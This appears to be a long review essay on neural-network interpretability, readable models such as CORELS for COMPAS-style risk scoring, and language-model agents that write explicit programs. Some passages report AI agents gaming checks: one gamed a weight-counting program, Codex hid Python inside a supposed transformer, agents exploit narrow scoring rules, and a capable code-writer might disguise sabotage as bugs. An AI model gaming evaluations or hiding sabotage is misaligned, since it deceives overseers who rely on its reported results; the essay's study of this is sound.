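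Even if a circuit can do a task when run alone, the full model may not do the task that way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, another researcher reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. This could happen because the search keeps whichever parts are enough for the task, whether or not the full model uses them that way.

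*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, has a similar problem. The researchers ran each circuit alone on 100 examples that the full model got wrong. Some circuits got up to 23.2% of them right, which the researchers took as further evidence that the circuits captured the intended behaviour. The circuits may well be good at the intended operations, but on the examples they got right, they gave different answers from the model, so they can't be accurate explanations of what the model did there.

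Other circuits can't reproduce the network's output on their own. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) presents circuits from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. When the researchers kept only a circuit, the output was about as weak as with a random circuit of the same size. They then restored the other features, starting with the most active. With 3% of them restored, the output reached 50% of its original strength, and with 4% it reached 98%. In the comparison tests it stayed below 25%. The circuit is important, but it needs a few per cent of the other features, and describing the circuit alone doesn't explain what those features contribute.

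### Interpretation done by AI systems

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain their network, and they wrote that researchers would have to automate the analysis to apply it to larger models. Researchers have since automated part of the search for the connections that matter. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes an early program, ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time. This is too slow for models with billions of weights, so later programs estimate the effect of each connection instead.

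In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what individual hidden units in an older model, GPT-2 XL, respond to. They showed GPT-4 how strongly a unit responded to each word of some text and asked for a short description. Then they gave GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict the unit's response to other text, with a score of 1 for a perfect prediction. They did this for all 307,200 units, and a little over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. This is the same test as running an explanation in place of the part it explains, and most of the descriptions failed it.

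Language models are now much better at this kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed this with the Breakout network, although Astra had written that network's weights to a plan. AI systems can also design small networks well. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), a more recent agent designed an adding transformer in eight minutes for $1.05. The transformer has five weights, half as many as the smallest one in the April ranking, and got all 10,010 test sums right.

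In its next session, the same system gamed the program that counts the weights. Similarly, when Papailiopoulos asked Codex for a transformer that could run programs, it wrote part of the calculation in ordinary Python and placed that inside the network. It listed these shortcuts when he asked about them. An AI system that writes explanations could likewise produce a description that scores well without being true, so the test has to be hard to game.

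Such a test exists for very small circuits. A program called a solver can compare the circuit with a proposed piece of Python code and either prove that the two agree on every input within a limited range or find an input on which they differ. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or why. But the computation needed grows quickly with the size of the circuit, which is the same difficulty Simas found with proofs about every possible picture.

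### Whether coverage is improving

In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. We can't determine whether coverage has gone up or down by comparing this estimate with the 0.3% of units in GPT-2 XL and the quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first number is a judgement about units by people who had studied them for years, the second is a score for automatic descriptions, and the third is a judgement about prompts. The later networks are also larger, and their tasks are harder.

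Researchers can now apply their methods to much larger models than in 2020, but their explanations haven't become more complete to the same degree. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and its explanation gives the right answer for essentially all of them. For models that write essays and code, the best explanations each cover only one prompt or one narrow skill.

Olah also wrote in 2020 that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged researchers to fully understand one. He suggested InceptionV1 because his team had already put a lot of work into it. Six years later, researchers were still revising the account of how it represents curves.

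## Tasks where a simple model would have done

Many learned programs work from a table with a few dozen facts about each person, for example to decide who gets a loan. On some of these tasks, a program that fits on an index card does about as well as a complex one. People who try to explain a large network usually assume that the task needed one, which is reasonable for recognising objects but less so for these tasks.

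### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, which he put at 98% of them, assumes a formula for the process that produced the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, and estimates the weights from the data. The smaller treats that process as unknown and looks for any program that predicts new cases well. Breiman had joined the smaller culture during 13 years as a consultant. He complained that other statisticians drew conclusions about the world from their formulas without checking how well the formulas predicted.

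Breiman accepted that accurate programs would be hard to read. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own method, the random forest, builds 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness, and predicts by taking a vote among them. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how 100 trees arrive at a vote. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, and his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

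He compared the two methods on ten sets of data. These are the error rates on five of them:

| Task | Inputs | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 pixels | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest was more accurate every time, but on diabetes it got only 11 more cases right in every 1,000 than the tree. A doctor who wants to see the reasons for a prediction might well prefer the tree.

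### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She says simple models often do about as well as random forests and neural networks on such tables if the data is well prepared.

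Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque program and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models predicted as well as opaque ones on FICO's data.

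Rudin also thinks that Breiman tested the wrong simple models. His trees came from a method called CART, which picks the most useful question at each step and never revises an earlier choice. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a better tree of the same size may exist, and that computers can now find one in seconds or minutes. She also counts generalized additive models as simple, so some of her disagreement with Breiman is about what "simple" means. These models add up a separate curve for each input, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall steeply through a person's twenties and then level off, whereas in a weighted sum each extra year has to change the total by the same amount.

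Rudin has spent much of her career developing readable models, and she chose the examples. But her best-known example uses public data that anyone can check.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Courts in the United States use a tool called COMPAS to help decide who gets bail or parole. It scores a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, drawing on more than 130 questions, including how often the person has moved house and whether a parent ever went to prison. The company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

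Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a short list of rules that could do the same job. Rudin was one of the researchers. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 6,907 records with no missing data. Within two years, 46% of these people faced a new criminal charge. The researchers' search program, CORELS, produced lists like this one:

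- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

To test CORELS, the researchers split the people into ten groups, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. CORELS produced a slightly different list each round, and on average the lists predicted correctly for about 66.5% of people. COMPAS predicted correctly for about 66.0%, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. Each program's accuracy typically varied by nearly two points between groups, so the half-point difference between them means little. Both were only about 12 points more accurate than predicting "no new charge"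 for everyone, which would be correct 54% of the time.

COMPAS isn't a complex learned program, so the comparison is weaker evidence about such programs than people often assume. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS, and that people could probably read it if the company published the formula. The result is still good evidence that the secret formula and the long questionnaire added no accuracy in Broward County. The researchers also compared CORELS with random forests and seven other training methods, which is a fairer test of learned complexity, and found no statistically significant differences. But most of those methods, including the forests, ran on default settings and received only 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they were between 18 and 20. A forest might have done better with exact ages and more facts.

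CORELS also had an advantage over COMPAS because it was trained on data about people from the same county and years as the people in the test. The comparison turned COMPAS's 1-to-10 score into a yes or no, which discards information that a judge would see.

Two equally accurate programs can also treat individuals very differently. If each is wrong about 34% of people, they could disagree about as many as 68%. But Angelino and colleagues found that the two programs made similar kinds of mistakes. Both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In these records, Black defendants tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone who reads the rule list can see why age and past crimes would have this effect, and can argue about whether the rules are fair. Reading the list doesn't settle that argument,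 partly because the records show whom the authorities charged, not who committed a crime.

In everyday use, a short list leaves fewer chances for data-entry mistakes, an advantage the test leaves out. Rudin considers the case where people enter 1% of the answers wrongly. The chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%, with 130 answers, compared with 3% with three.

### How CORELS searches

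CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. In the Broward County test the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule could improve the score only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the cases, or about 31 people. The rules could use about 122 conditions, which allows about 25 billion lists of five rules because the order of the rules matters.

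CORELS can skip most of the lists because a list uses the first rule that fits a person, so later rules can't correct a mistake made by earlier ones. A list therefore can't score lower than its first two rules do. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of people wrong. Its score, the error rate plus 0.005 per rule, is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If two other rules already get 34% wrong, every list that begins with them will score at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35. Lower scores are better, so CORELS can discard all of those lists, including about 1.7 million with five rules.

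Another shortcut uses people whose records look the same. Suppose 100 people match on every feature, and 60 of them faced a new charge. Any program that sees only these features must give all 100 the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least 40. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to its minimum penalty. The search took about a minute with this shortcut and several others, but without this one it ran out of memory after two hours, before it had finished.

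CORELS usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the minute proving that no other list scored better. People who search by hand can't normally give such a proof. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions CORELS received, and someone still had to choose the age bands used in those conditions.

The search also weakens the critics' premise that programmers would have found any short program that existed. Doctors have written scoring systems by hand for decades, and Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build one by adding and removing items and rounding numbers. RiskSLIM, a program that searches for the best whole-number points, helped him finish. For predicting an arrest within three years of release, RiskSLIM produced a list of five items. For example, someone gets one point for being aged 18 to 24 and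 another for having at least two prior arrests. The formula from the spam filter, with a constant of −1, converts the score to a probability. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which gives a predicted risk of 1/(1+e^−1), or 73%.

### Rashomon sets

Breiman noticed that very different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a weighted sum, and many of them may come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

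Breiman took this as a reason to distrust statisticians who fitted one formula and claimed it described how nature produced the data. Rudin uses the same effect to argue for simple models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some chosen margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, she argues, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Noise helps to explain why the set might be large. Noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs can't predict, like the 40 unavoidable errors in the group of 100. Suppose 40% of men in their thirties with one prior offence will face a new charge. If a training set contains 25 such men, there is about a 15% chance that 13 or more of them will face one. A complex program might then learn to predict a new charge for all such men, and would be right about 40% of them in future, when predicting no new charge would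 be right about 60%. Rudin argues that noise therefore makes complex programs do worse on new data, which leads people to consider only simpler ones. A larger share of the simpler programs are about equally good.

A large Rashomon set doesn't always contain a simple model, though. Suppose a bank has 200 weak fraud rules like those in the earlier example, where a majority vote of 101 was right 98% of the time. Any 101 of the 200 would do equally well, which gives about 9 × 10^58 programs. But every program that gets close to 98% needs dozens of rules. Rudin's argument also requires that simple models can closely imitate the complex ones, which has to be checked for each task. In this example they can't. There is also very little noise, because the rules together almost determine the answer.

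Newer networks for tables suggest that Rudin overstated the case in 2025 when she wrote that neural networks haven't "made a dent" on many noisy problems, because they can't. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Hollmann and colleagues reported that it was more accurate, on average, than carefully tuned collections of trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. But they compared it mainly with other complex programs, and an average over many data sets doesn't show how much it would improve on the best short list for a task as noisy as predicting new charges.

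### Measuring the gap

Developers can find out whether a simple model is enough by training one first, then a complex one, and comparing them on cases that neither has seen. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Her stronger proposal is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

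Suppose a simple model gets 66% right on a test set of 1,000 cases, and a complex model gets 67% right on a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.66 × 0.34/1,000 + 0.67 × 0.33/1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 1-point gap is less than half of that, so the data don't show that the complex model is better. They don't show that the models are equal either, because the usual 95% range is about two standard errors each way, from 3 points worse to 5 points better for the complex model. To detect a 1-point gap this way, you would need about 18,000 cases in each test set.

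It is better to test both models on the same cases. With separate test sets, one model may simply get easier cases. With a shared set, the cases that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. The results might look like this:

| | Complex model right | Complex model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model right | 640 | 20 |
| Simple model wrong | 30 | 310 |

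The accuracies are still 66% and 67%, but the models disagree on only 50 cases. The standard error is now about √50/1,000, or 0.7 points, and the range runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. This still doesn't prove there is a gap, but it makes a gap of 5 points very unlikely. If the models had disagreed on 300 cases, the standard error would have been 1.7 points. Testing both models on the same cases therefore helps most when they usually agree.

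Accuracy can be the wrong thing to compare when one outcome is rare. Angelino and colleagues also tested CORELS on 325,800 police searches in New York, about 3% of which turned up a weapon. A program that always predicts "no weapon" would be about 97% accurate but would find no weapons. They therefore compared how many of the weapons each program would find and how many people the police would have to search.

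Someone also has to decide how large a gap in accuracy to accept. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) points out that a problem can be simple if a rough answer is enough and complex if you need more accuracy. It treats using a complex model on a simple problem as a mistake that should be fixed by choosing a better model, not by explaining the complex one. A bank that must legally explain its refusals might give up a point of accuracy for a readable model, while a company that recommends films might not.

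### Pictures, sound and text

Simple models do much worse on raw pictures, sound and text. Breiman's handwritten digits were grids of 16 by 16 pixels, and the single tree made nearly three times as many errors on them as the forest. Each question in such a tree might be whether one pixel is darker than a certain shade. Writing the same digit slightly further to the left changes many of the answers. Rudin agrees that the choice of method matters for pixels and sound files, and that a short list of rules about individual pixels makes no sense.

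These tasks also have little noise. As Rudin says, a picture of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two people with identical records may behave differently. So a rare pattern in pictures is more likely to be real than one in criminal records. A large network can keep improving by learning more of these rare patterns in pictures.

The amount of noise, as well as the kind of input, seems to affect whether a simple model is enough. Breiman's breast cancer data was a table with only nine inputs, but it had little noise, and the forest made half as many errors as the tree. Both methods made many errors in classifying types of glass, but the forest's error rate was still more than 8 percentage points lower. A high error rate may come from noise, but it may also come from a model that is too simple or has too few examples, so we still need to compare the simple model with the complex one.

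Rudin's group has tried to make image recognition more readable with networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that the network is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on. The addition is easy to follow, but the weights that compare two throats are as hard to read as those of the whisker detector. A short program can do the last step once something else has turned the raw input into meaningful features, as language models can now do for text.

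## Explicit programs written by language models

A programmer who calls a task too complex to program by hand may only mean that the rules would fill tens of thousands of lines, and that nobody would pay for the years of writing and maintenance. A language model can write that much code cheaply and rewrite it whenever the task changes. The rules in the resulting program are explicit, as in a hand-written one, but no person chose them.

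Explicit code is precise enough to run, so it serves as an executable explanation of its own behavior. If language models can write programs that match neural networks on tasks that programmers gave up on, then the programmers failed partly because their time was expensive. The code might still be long, and there might be no one who understands it.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built two well-known systems that use a language model to search for programs, FunSearch and later AlphaEvolve. FunSearch gives the model a description of a function's inputs and the kind of output it must return, then runs and scores each version the model writes (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025, *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*). In later rounds, it gives the model earlier versions with their scores to improve on. AlphaEvolve uses larger models and new ways of keeping the versions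 varied.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method needs. Like Kepler's laws, the new method was a short solution that people had missed.

### LeaPR: features written on demand

FunSearch prompts a language model to write one function that performs the whole task. Poesia and Sampaio prompt a language model to write many small functions, each of which computes one feature, and use decision trees to combine the features. They call the result LeaPR, short for learned programmatic representations.

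Their chess example shows why trees need good features. If each split in a tree can only test which piece stands on one square, each test reveals little about who is winning, and there may be a queen on a square that is never tested. A six-line Python function can add up the value of each side's pieces, and with that one number even a small tree predicts the winner much better than chance.

They tried two ways of getting features from a language model. F2 looks for features that are useful across the whole task:

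1. Train a random forest on all the features written so far.
2. Measure how much each feature contributes to the forest's predictions.
3. Show the language model the most useful features and a random selection of the others, with their scores.
4. Ask for ten new features, add them to the list, and repeat 100 times.

F2 rescores every feature in each round. If it scored features only by how much they improved the predictions when they were added, the earliest would always look best, because there were almost no other features at that point.

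D-ID3 grows a single tree and asks for features that repair its weakest part:

1. Start with all the training examples in one group, called a leaf.
2. Find the leaf that accounts for the most error.
3. Show the language model the questions that lead to that leaf, along with some of the examples in it and their correct answers, and ask for features that would tell them apart.
4. Test the new features, and any proposed earlier on the same path, and split the leaf using the feature and cut-off that separate the examples best.
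5. Repeat 1,000 times, and keep the features that the finished tree uses.

For example, one leaf in the tree for handwritten digits contained mostly 8s and 5s. The language model wrote a 30-line function that counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because an 8 is made of closed loops and a 5 is not. For image tasks, the researchers gave the model only the labels, not the pictures.

Poesia and Sampaio trained a random forest of 500 trees on the features each method produced. The table gives their best result on each measure. The chess task was to predict Stockfish's estimates of who is winning. The text task was to tell human writing from AI writing. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses AI texts or labels human texts as AI-written.

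| Measure | LeaPR | Neural network | Random forest on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: correlation with Stockfish's estimates | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Chess: chooses the same move as Stockfish | 33.5% | 30.3% | 14.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Human or AI text: F1 | 98.8 | 99.0 | not tested |

The chess result is the most impressive, because LeaPR trained on 200,000 positions and the network on 50 million. But more positions hardly helped LeaPR, whereas the same kind of network chose Stockfish's move 58.5% of the time when other researchers trained it on 500 million. LeaPR's two chess figures also come from features written by different language models. Using features written by GPT-4o mini gave the best correlation but matched Stockfish's move only 17.2% of the time, not far above the 11.4%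 expected from random moves.

The picture results are weaker than they look. A forest given only raw pixels already does well on these small pictures, and the written features removed about 30% of its errors on digits but only 2% on clothes. LeaPR still made more than twice as many errors on digits as the best network. One likely reason for the difference between chess and pictures is that people have written thousands of books about what matters in a chess position, but very little about how to tell a shirt from a coat in a grid of grey pixels. Poesia and Sampaio add that each of their features is computed directly from the input and can't build on other features, as the later layers of a network do. Newer language models might also write better features than the two small, now outdated ones they used.

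One chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 139 hours. The reader would then know what each feature measures, but would still have to work out how the model's 500 trees combine its hundreds of features.

### Breakout, from 387 points to 864

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a coding agent that improved game-playing programs by editing their rules. Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs simulated games, and wanted players that needed little computation to test it with. He asked OpenAI's agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, to write a strategy for Breakout, but the result was mediocre. He then asked it to repeatedly play whole games, record the results, watch videos of its failures, edit the code and check that the score hadn't dropped.

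The agent first worked out which bytes of the game's memory held the positions of the ball and paddle. An early version of its program scored 99. A later version, which scored 387, predicted where the ball would come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. It kept returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a loop in which it hit no more bricks. The agent found the loop by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps of the game.

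To break the loop, the agent added a rule that applied after 1,024 steps without a point. The paddle then aimed 12 pixels to one side of the ball's predicted landing place, later 12 pixels to the other side, and then 6 pixels each way, so that the ball bounced off at a new angle. This raised the score to 507.

The program next had trouble with fast balls low on the screen, because the paddle moved too far ahead of them and drifted away. The agent changed the program to aim three steps ahead of these balls instead of six, and the score jumped to 839.

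The last 25 points took many attempts, most of which changed nothing. With few bricks left, the deliberate offset was pulling the paddle away from the ball. The new version shrank the offset over the last eight steps before the ball arrived, once the first wall of bricks was gone. An offset of 12 pixels fell to 6 when the ball was four steps away and to 0 when it met the paddle. The agent also corrected the paddle's position by two pixels to allow for the delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The program then scored the maximum, 864, in all three games.

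The agent later replaced the part that read the game's memory with code that finds the ball and paddle on the screen. This version scored 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns that those steps don't include the play that went into finding the rules.

Programmers can write a good Breakout player by hand. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) reports that a simple rule-based player, which received the positions of the ball and paddle, averaged 553 points over 100 games and once scored 856. This player and the agent were tested in different settings, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the agent's main contribution seems to have been finding and fixing the remaining faults without help.

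### Robots, Atari games and a memorised route

Weng gave the agent similar freedom with Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. The agent's first program swung the left and right legs in opposite phase, following sine waves, and averaged about 2,290 points. Corrections for turning and a more complicated rhythm raised the score to 3,162. The agent then added planning. At each step, the program tried dozens of small changes to the next few movements in a physics simulation, then made the first movement of the best plan. After further adjustments, it averaged about 6,000 points over five runs. A program of the same kind averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

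Weng says both scores are in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on rewards. But the comparison favors the written programs because they use a simulation while controlling movement, which trained networks for these tasks normally don't. To use such a program, a real robot would need an accurate simulation of itself and the ground.

To test whether the method worked beyond a few chosen examples, Weng ran it on 57 Atari games, with no one giving the agent hints during the runs. He ran each game three times with access to the game's memory and three times with only the screen, for a total of 342 runs. He scaled the scores so that 1 matches a human player. With the better type of input for each game, the median score was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two standard versions of PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

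The written programs improved faster at first. After a million steps of play, their median was about 0.3, clearly ahead of the networks, but by ten million steps the networks had overtaken them. As Weng says, counting steps leaves out the computation the agent used to read logs and write code. It also leaves out any text about Atari games that GPT-5.4 was trained on, whereas a PPO network starts from random weights.

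The agent did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, a game about finding keys and avoiding traps. Its best program scored 400 points by replaying 86 stored moves, with almost no reaction to what was on the screen. Anyone can read that list in a few minutes, but it includes no instructions for when a move goes wrong. Weng thinks such games need programs that can store long plans and recover from mistakes, which is hard to do with ordinary if-then rules.

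He also can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in plain Python without a neural network. He would use small networks to recognise objects and written code for the rules that act on them.

Weng published this work on his own website without peer review, and Codex wrote the experiment reports. The results call for some caution because coding agents have been known to exploit scoring rules. But Weng also published the programs, the logs and the commands for repeating the main results, so readers don't have to rely on Codex's reports.

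### Tests by other researchers

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had already used language models to refine Python programs that play Atari games, and reported results competitive with deep reinforcement learning.

Other groups have since tested Weng's version. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, used it to control simulated fluids. A typical problem is to reduce the drag on a cylinder by blowing small jets into the flow around it. The agents had to write explicit rules without neural networks, using the same measurements and number of simulations as the best available reinforcement learning programs. The agents' rules matched or beat the learned networks on 10 of 13 tasks.

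This is better evidence than the Atari scores, because both sides were allowed the same number of simulations. The tasks also suit written rules, because controllers in this field typically receive a limited number of readings, such as measurements from probes in the fluid. No one has to write code that finds features in an image, such as a whisker detector.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) compared agents' programs with 1,920 programs that people had written for Tsinghua University's annual contest. Each of the contest's 12 games was new to that year's contestants. An agent received the rules, could play up to 128 matches against opponents of its choice, and could test its program against the whole field 16 times. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, came first in six games, and no agent came first in the other six.

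One of the agents took its program for the game Dorado from 41st place to second. Players in Dorado mine gold and use it to recruit and upgrade heroes. The program rose to 14th when it stopped sending several heroes to the same mine, since extra miners add nothing, and then to third when it spent gold on two heroes instead of spreading upgrades among all of them. Two other changes dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and the agent went back to its best version. The same agent also kept revising its programs for three other games, but they hardly improved.

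Agents came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in one of the six with the longest. If the wins were distributed at random, a split at least this uneven in favour of the shorter rules would happen about 4% of the time. Long rules may be harder for an agent to turn into good play, but their length doesn't measure how hard the game is, since Go has shorter rules by the same count than any of the 12 games.

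### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, proposed building even advanced AI systems as plain code. Language models would write the code in small changes, and each change would have to pass human review and automatic checks before being accepted. Small neural networks could handle narrow tasks that proved too hard for plain code. They argued that reviewers could then see a system's goals and find out when and why any part was added.

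They pointed out that Stockfish gained more than 700 rating points before it had a neural network, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also estimated how much code a broadly capable system might need. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines, the size they gave for Apple's macOS. The number of concepts is generous because it assumes the person never sleeps. But ten lines per concept is a guess, and nobody has written a program that reliably detects whiskers in so few lines.

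Their prototype recognised one kind of flower in photographs. They trained separate small networks to recognise petals, flower centres, leaves and stems, and combined the results. The combined system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%, while a single network trained on the whole task got 92%. They could replace the petal network with one they had trained separately, with no noticeable loss, which suggests the parts were independent. But the parts were learned programs, so the prototype provides little evidence about plain code.

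One reader of the post objected that reviewers would have to catch every bug to be safe, because a clever and untrustworthy author could disguise sabotage as a bug. They cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, often through what seems an honest mistake. They suggested that strict limits on how the code could be written might make catching every bug possible. Another reader wanted to see a demonstration with text, and proposed starting from a small language model that writes children's stories. A more sympathetic reader said people already use this approach on a small scale whenever they ask an AI tool for a text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier.

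In reply to a comment about sharing the work among many reviewers, Segerie and Gédéon said they weren't sure that weaker code reviewers would keep a system safe. Their plan also depends on a very capable language model to write the code. They couldn't guarantee that this model would be safe, so they wanted laboratories to keep it confined.

### Correct rules that made people play worse

Code that people can read line by line may still not help them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people played a game better after seeing rules that a program had learned. The game had the same structure as noughts and crosses, but players claimed territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers had first tried ordinary noughts and crosses, but many people already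 played it well, and the rules had no consistent effect.

The learned rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, chosen so that after your opponent blocks it you can use the rule for winning in two.

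The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone saw the right answers to nine practice questions, and half also saw those answers explained in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. On a second test, the people who had seen explanations did better than the others at winning in two moves (p = 0.028, which means a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time) but worse at winning in three (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference to winning in one. A separate comparison of nine students was too small to show anything.

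Ai and colleagues think a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the answer. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort. The rule for winning in three moves has seven parts when written out in full, but people's descriptions of their strategies suggested they could manage only two to four. The researchers estimated this limit from the same experiments, so it still needs to be tested on new people and other games.

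The three-move rule was correct, and a computer that followed it would win. It harmed people who had only a few practice questions to learn it. An engineer who has weeks and can run the code is in a better position, but the rule had only seven parts, which makes it a very small program.

### Testing and editing code that few people read

Explicit code has a practical advantage even if nobody reads all of it, because people can examine one function at a time. Poesia and Sampaio trained a LeaPR model to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird pictured on land, but only 84% of those pictured on water. They examined one of its mistakes and found that two of the three most influential features measured green vegetation in the middle of the picture. They could read this in the functions' own descriptions. With an ordinary network, researchers would first have had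 to find such a feature among the hidden units and work out what it responded to.

An engineer could delete the vegetation functions and retrain the trees, but that might not be enough if other functions measure something similar. In the model that detects AI writing, two of the three most influential features were based on quotation marks. One was the share of quotation marks that are curly. People's texts tended to use all curly marks or all straight ones, while AI texts often mixed them. Deleting this feature would leave much of the same information in the other.

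Tests help keep a long program working. After an agent fixes a fault, it can save the game in which the fault appeared and replay it after every later edit. DEC's engineers struggled to keep up with XCON's thousands of changing rules, and Weng argues that coding agents make such upkeep practical. He also warns that a new rule may break an old ability that no test covers, an agent may exploit a test that is too narrow, and a program that only grows may become too tangled even for the agent to maintain. He therefore wants agents to keep simplifying the code as well as adding to it. In his view, 500 lines in separate, well-tested parts can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another.

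A language model can write a rule for every case in a long tail, but the program will be long, and a person who wants to know the rules still has to read them.

The language model that wrote the code is itself a learned program. You can ask it why a line is there, but its answer may be no more reliable than Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1. This hardly matters for Breakout, because anyone can change the 12-pixel offset to 5 and see how the score changes. It matters much more for code whose failures are rare or expensive, because a reviewer can't simply try each change.

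## Which explanations help when the right rule is unknown

A reviewer needs some way to judge the reasons a program gives. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that anyone who can judge the reasons for a decision could have written the program by hand. The critics' argument about short explanations reaches a similar conclusion, but it depends on the explanation's length rather than on what the reader already knows.

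### Robbins's dilemma

Microsoft, Google and many other organisations have published principles that call for AI systems to explain their decisions. The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks these principles are meant to keep people in control. Someone who knows why a program made a decision can accept it, challenge it or overrule it. If a program labels a convicted person high-risk, the judge needs to know which facts about the person led to that label. A description of the mechanism, such as that the person's data resembled the data of other high-risk people, doesn't help the judge decide whether to accept the label.

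Suppose a police officer calls a prisoner high-risk and the judge asks why. The judge may accept the label if the officer answers that the prisoner threatened to do much more harm once she was free, but should reject it if the answer is that she has dark skin and looks menacing.

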